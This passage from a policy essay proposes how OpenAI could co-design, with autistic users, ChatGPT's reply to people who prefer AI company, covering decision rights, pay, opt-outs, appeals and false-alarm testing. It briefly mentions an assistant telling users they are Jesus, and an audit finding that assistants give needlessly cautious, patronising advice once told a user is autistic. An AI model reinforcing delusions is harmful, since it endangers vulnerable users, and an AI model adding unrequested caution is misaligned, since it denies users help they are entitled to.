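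It also matters who chooses the participants. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 AI projects that used participatory methods, and in 74 of them the project's leaders picked the participants. OpenAI could instead ask disability-led organisations to nominate half of the 12 and fill the other places through an open call. It would have to check replies to the call carefully. Lee and colleagues received 502 responses to a survey that paid four dollars, and kept 43 after removing spam and poor-quality answers.

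### Pay and accessible formats

AASPIRE pays its community partners whenever it has money to pay academics, staff or study participants. Its emails to partners follow a template with headings for purpose, actions needed, deadline, pay and details, so partners know whether a task is paid before they agree to it. OpenAI pays its engineers, so on this principle it should pay everyone in the group.

Since 2007, AASPIRE has held meetings by text chat. Nicolaidis and colleagues report that this made it easier for autistic partners to take part and gave the others some experience of communicating in a way that didn't come naturally to them. Partners receive materials in advance, and the facilitator announces each change of topic. Some partners also have a preliminary meeting or one-to-one support.

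Taking part in writing doesn't suit everybody. When AASPIRE ran a study only online and in writing, people with less education were under-represented, so it added in-person options and software that reads questions aloud. One member's accommodation can also conflict with another's, so the guidelines tell teams to discuss these conflicts and review everyone's needs regularly.

The guidelines come from 12 years of experience in three partnerships, including the records of 119 meetings. Seven of the ten people who wrote them are autistic. The guidelines are practical lessons, and nobody has tested them against another way of working. The lack of testing matters less for advice about agendas and pay than it would for a medical treatment.

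### What the group controls

Participants in AI projects usually have little influence beyond the user interface. Delgado and colleagues studied 80 projects, and participants influenced the interface in all of them. They had a say over the model itself, such as the threshold at which it classifies something, in only eight. None of the projects let participants decide against using AI.

A group that could only reword OpenAI's reply would be in the same position. The group should also be able to decide that the assistant needn't comment when someone says they prefer AI. If the group keeps the question, it should help decide what would justify also encouraging the user to contact other people. Missing work or losing touch with friends the user misses might count, but a small social life wouldn't.

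| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to respond to the remark at all | The group and OpenAI, by agreement |
| The wording | The group |
| Which signs justify encouraging human contact | The group and OpenAI, by agreement |
| How many false alarms and missed cases are acceptable | The group and OpenAI, by agreement |
| How to respond to imminent danger | OpenAI, with clinical advice |
| Duties set by law, such as a protocol for suicidal users | Legislators |

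The group should not control the response to imminent danger, because a mistake could kill someone who never agreed to let these 16 people take that risk for them. There is also little disagreement about what the basic response should be. Members could still propose new danger signs, such as a flat statement about not being here next month, but they couldn't remove one without the clinicians' consent. This would make the danger rule easier to tighten than to loosen, so OpenAI should show the group how often the rule raises false alarms.

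OpenAI would have to define imminent danger narrowly and in writing before anyone joined the co-design group. Otherwise it could win any argument by calling it a safety issue. It would also have to make the "Respect real-world ties" rule in its Model Spec open to change. If users still couldn't override that rule, the group might spend months designing an opt-out that OpenAI couldn't offer.

Members need to know all this at the start. One of AASPIRE's partners had worked on another project that promised shared power but gave community members only an advisory role. She told Nicolaidis and colleagues that she would have been less frustrated if the researchers had been clear about that role.

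### When members disagree

Some members will want the assistant to push back more. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* proposes "beneficial friction" to stop autistic users from becoming dependent, because someone who hands all their planning to ChatGPT may lose the ability to plan. Other members will reply that they never had that ability and were using the assistant to escape friction.

AASPIRE makes decisions with a "five-finger" method, in which people show how strongly they support a proposal instead of just voting yes or no. This can reveal whether someone who objects to a reply merely dislikes it or couldn't live with it. Discussion also sometimes produces an option that nobody had suggested. Some of AASPIRE's partners wanted survey answers like "most of the time" to come with percentages, but others were uncomfortable with mathematics. The group settled on pictures of cylinders filled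 to different levels.

When the group can't agree, it should keep each member's rating and reasons instead of publishing an average. If all four clinicians approve a reply and seven of the 12 neurodivergent members reject it, an average would make the reply look mildly controversial and hide the disagreement between the clinicians and most of the neurodivergent members. Members should also rate whole conversations instead of single messages. Rizvi describes a sentence that annotators could hardly classify until the surrounding sentences showed them that it referred to the myth that vaccines cause autism. Similarly, a user who writes "I like talking to you more than people" could be joking, complaining about a colleague or saying goodbye.

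If disagreement remains, the less intrusive version could become the default, with the other available as a setting. OpenAI would publish the objections alongside the result.

Nicolaidis and colleagues warn against dismissing disagreement from autistic partners. They have heard autism researchers blame conflicts on the partners' inflexibility, or decide that anyone who argues so well isn't disabled enough to represent others. Researchers who work with other marginalised groups learn to treat the same conflicts as a sign that they should share more power.

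### Default, setting or opt-in

The group's decisions could reach users in three ways:

- **Default:** the assistant asks every user the short question once, whatever their diagnosis, and offers no advice unless it sees the signs the group has agreed on.
- **Setting:** a user can turn the question and the advice off. The response to imminent danger stays on.
- **Opt-in:** a user who is worried about their own habits can ask the assistant to encourage them to see people, and can name the people.

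Users don't have to tell OpenAI that they are autistic to use any of these features. That protects their privacy, and it avoids giving a model the label that made advice more cautious in the Virginia Tech audit. Wohn and colleagues, who ran that audit, borrow a test for such features from feminist research on consent. Under this test, a person's agreement should be voluntary, informed, specific, easy to undo and not a burden. The last requirement conflicts with the others, because the more precisely users can specify what they want, the more work they have to do.

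Settings can easily leave users to fix flaws in a company's design. Wohn and colleagues note that people asking for help may not know what kind of help they need. Lee and colleagues describe people who kept long documents about their companions outside ChatGPT, pruned them regularly and rewrote their instructions to get around new guardrails. In the #keep4o posts that Lai analysed, some users complained of losing the time they had spent learning GPT-4o's quirks and building their work around it.

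The default matters most because many people will never open the settings. OpenAI should also carry a user's choice over to each new model. If it asked again after every update, an autistic user would have to decline several times a year.

### How users appeal

A user who finds the reply patronising should be able to say so in one step, by choosing "this doesn't fit me" under the message. The assistant would then stop raising the subject in that conversation, show which sign had prompted the advice, and offer to turn off such advice permanently. If the problem came back, the user could ask for a human review, and OpenAI would have to answer within, say, 14 days.

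The group would see the number of complaints each month and any conversations users had agreed to share. If it found a pattern, it could reopen the design. Complaints can't replace a proper test, because people who have been told all their lives that they misread others may assume the assistant is right and not complain. Some users will also need pictures or a supporter's help to complain.

### Testing for false alarms

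Here a false alarm means that the assistant encourages someone to seek human company when their use of AI is doing them no harm. Suppose it makes this mistake in 1% of risk-free conversations with users in general and 3% of those with autistic users, the rates in the invented example used earlier. A test needs enough conversations to tell these rates apart. The usual formula for the number in each group is

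*n* = (*z*₁ + *z*₂)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The two rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂. The value of *z*₁ is 1.96 if the testers accept a 5% chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist. The value of *z*₂ is 0.84 if they want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. This gives

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.0099 + 0.0291) / 0.02²
= 7.84 × 0.039 / 0.0004
≈ 764

A slightly more exact formula gives a requirement of 768 risk-free conversations per group. The testers would expect about eight false alarms in one group and 23 in the other. If the true rates were 1% and 2%, a test of this size would detect the difference only slightly more than a third of the time. Detecting it reliably would take about 2,300 conversations per group.

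The calculation assumes that the conversations are independent, which in practice means one per person. If one man's late-night messages trigger the advice on Monday, they will probably do so again on Tuesday. If each volunteer supplies ten conversations, and results from the same person have a correlation of 0.2, the required number rises by a factor of 1 + (9 × 0.2), or 2.8, to about 2,160 conversations in each group, from 216 people.

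If clinicians alone decide which conversations are risk-free, and they misread autistic people in the way Milton describes, they will mark some harmless conversations as risky. The detector's false alarms on those conversations will then count as correct detections. The volunteers should report how they were at the time, and autistic and clinical raters should judge the conversations separately before comparing answers.

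### Testing for missed cases

An assistant that never gave the advice would have no false alarms, so the test must also measure how often the assistant fails to give it to people who need it. In its October 2025 account, OpenAI accepts some false positives to detect a useful share of unsafe conversations. By the same formula, distinguishing a detector that finds 90% of harmful cases from one that finds 80% takes about 200 harmful cases per group.

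These are much harder to collect. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15% for emotional reliance, a random sample would need about 133,000 people to include 200 who showed signs of it. Not all of the 200 would be harmed, and finding them would mean searching a vast number of private conversations. It would be better to ask people who believe they became too dependent to donate old conversations, and to pay them and offer support while they reread them. These volunteers would already have noticed their problem, so the test would still provide little evidence about people who haven't.

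The testers would also need to check that the new reply doesn't make danger harder to detect. If a suicidal user skips the question and drops the subject, the danger detector has less evidence than if the old reply had started an argument. OpenAI could randomly give consenting adults the old reply or the new one, then compare how many went on to mention serious distress. Some weeks later, it should ask both groups about their loneliness, their work and whether they felt the assistant had understood them. The trial of adapted safety plans didn't compare old and new versions in this way, but a company with a billion users has no excuse for leaving that out.

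Comparing groups requires knowing who is autistic, and that information is risky to hold. Wohn and colleagues cite earlier research in which autistic people feared that a leak would expose what they had told an AI model about their diagnosis. A university could recruit the volunteers, including people who identify as autistic without a diagnosis, and keep the list of names. It would give OpenAI the error rates for each group without names, then delete the list. OpenAI might still be able to recognise someone from a donated conversation, so volunteers should be able to remove passages from a conversation before donating it.

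### How co-design could become a cover

Even if the test went well, OpenAI could announce that autistic people had "co-designed" ChatGPT when they had only reworked one reply. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, call this "participation-washing". They describe workshops that cities require before granting permission to build, where experts listen politely and then do what they had already planned. They also doubt that a company can do much better, because it profits from selling one product everywhere, while real partnerships depend on particular people and need constant upkeep.

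Their view has some historical support. *Power to the People?* (2022) recounts how large American companies adopted participatory design for office technology in the 1970s and 1980s. Consumers got somewhat better products, but the people who took part didn't necessarily benefit and were very unlikely to gain any power. That result might be enough for someone who only wants a better reply from an AI system, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who thinks disabled people have a right to share in the decision.

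Most failures are probably less cynical. Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who had worked on participatory AI projects, and many had wanted to share more power than their deadlines and budgets allowed. One said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but argued that this was better than nothing. Of the 68 projects that asked people about their preferences or values, 57 did so only once.

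Some projects also used stand-ins for the people affected, including algorithms. An AI company would find this especially tempting, since it could instruct a model to play an autistic user and quickly collect a thousand opinions. But models like those in the audit might well generate approval for the advice that some autistic people find patronising.

Even autism researchers, who have thought about co-design for longer, seldom share much power with community members. Tan and colleagues classed 31% of the studies they reviewed as consulting and 19% as co-production. Community members led or fully controlled only 6%, and none of the five studies they fully controlled had any funding. In the 26 studies labelled as co-design, people helped to make a product or treatment but rarely had much influence over how the study was run. These figures may slightly understate the community's power, because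 the team counted any study with community input at a single stage as consulting, even if the community had the final say at that stage. The review also fell short of the team's own ideal, since autistic people helped to plan it, screen the studies and interpret the results, but did not help to extract the data because of time constraints and staff changes.

OpenAI could make a cover-up harder by publishing what the group asked for, what it got, and the reasons for every refusal. A written agreement preventing either side from changing the reply alone would do more, particularly if the disability-led organisations that nominated members could publicly withdraw. They would lose that leverage if OpenAI paid for most of their other work.

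### Cost, delay and urgent harm

Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle. If 16 members each worked 40 hours at $60 an hour, OpenAI would pay them $38,400. Paying 432 people $50 each for the false-alarm test would add $21,600, bringing the total to $60,000. Staff time, the university's work and the search for missed cases could multiply that total several times, but it would still be a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size.

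A more serious problem is that the process might take six months, and OpenAI has replaced ChatGPT's main models faster than that. A group that perfected one model's wording could find that the next model wrote something else. The group should therefore add examples of good and bad replies to the guide that OpenAI uses to train and score its models. OpenAI could apply those examples to each new model, and repeat at least the false-alarm test before release.

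Six months is also too long to wait if an assistant is telling people that they are Jesus. In an emergency, OpenAI should act at once on clinical advice and consult the group afterwards. So that the emergency measure does not become permanent by default, it could expire after 90 days unless the group agreed to keep it or OpenAI published evidence that ending it would put lives at risk.

The sample reply isn't that kind of emergency. Emotional reliance usually develops over weeks or months, and the existing reply would stay in place while the group worked, so nobody would lose protection because of the delay. Some users would keep hearing that they deserve connection with others, which is irritating but bearable for another six months. The case for waiting is weaker when there is no safeguard at all, because people who need one go without while the group meets.
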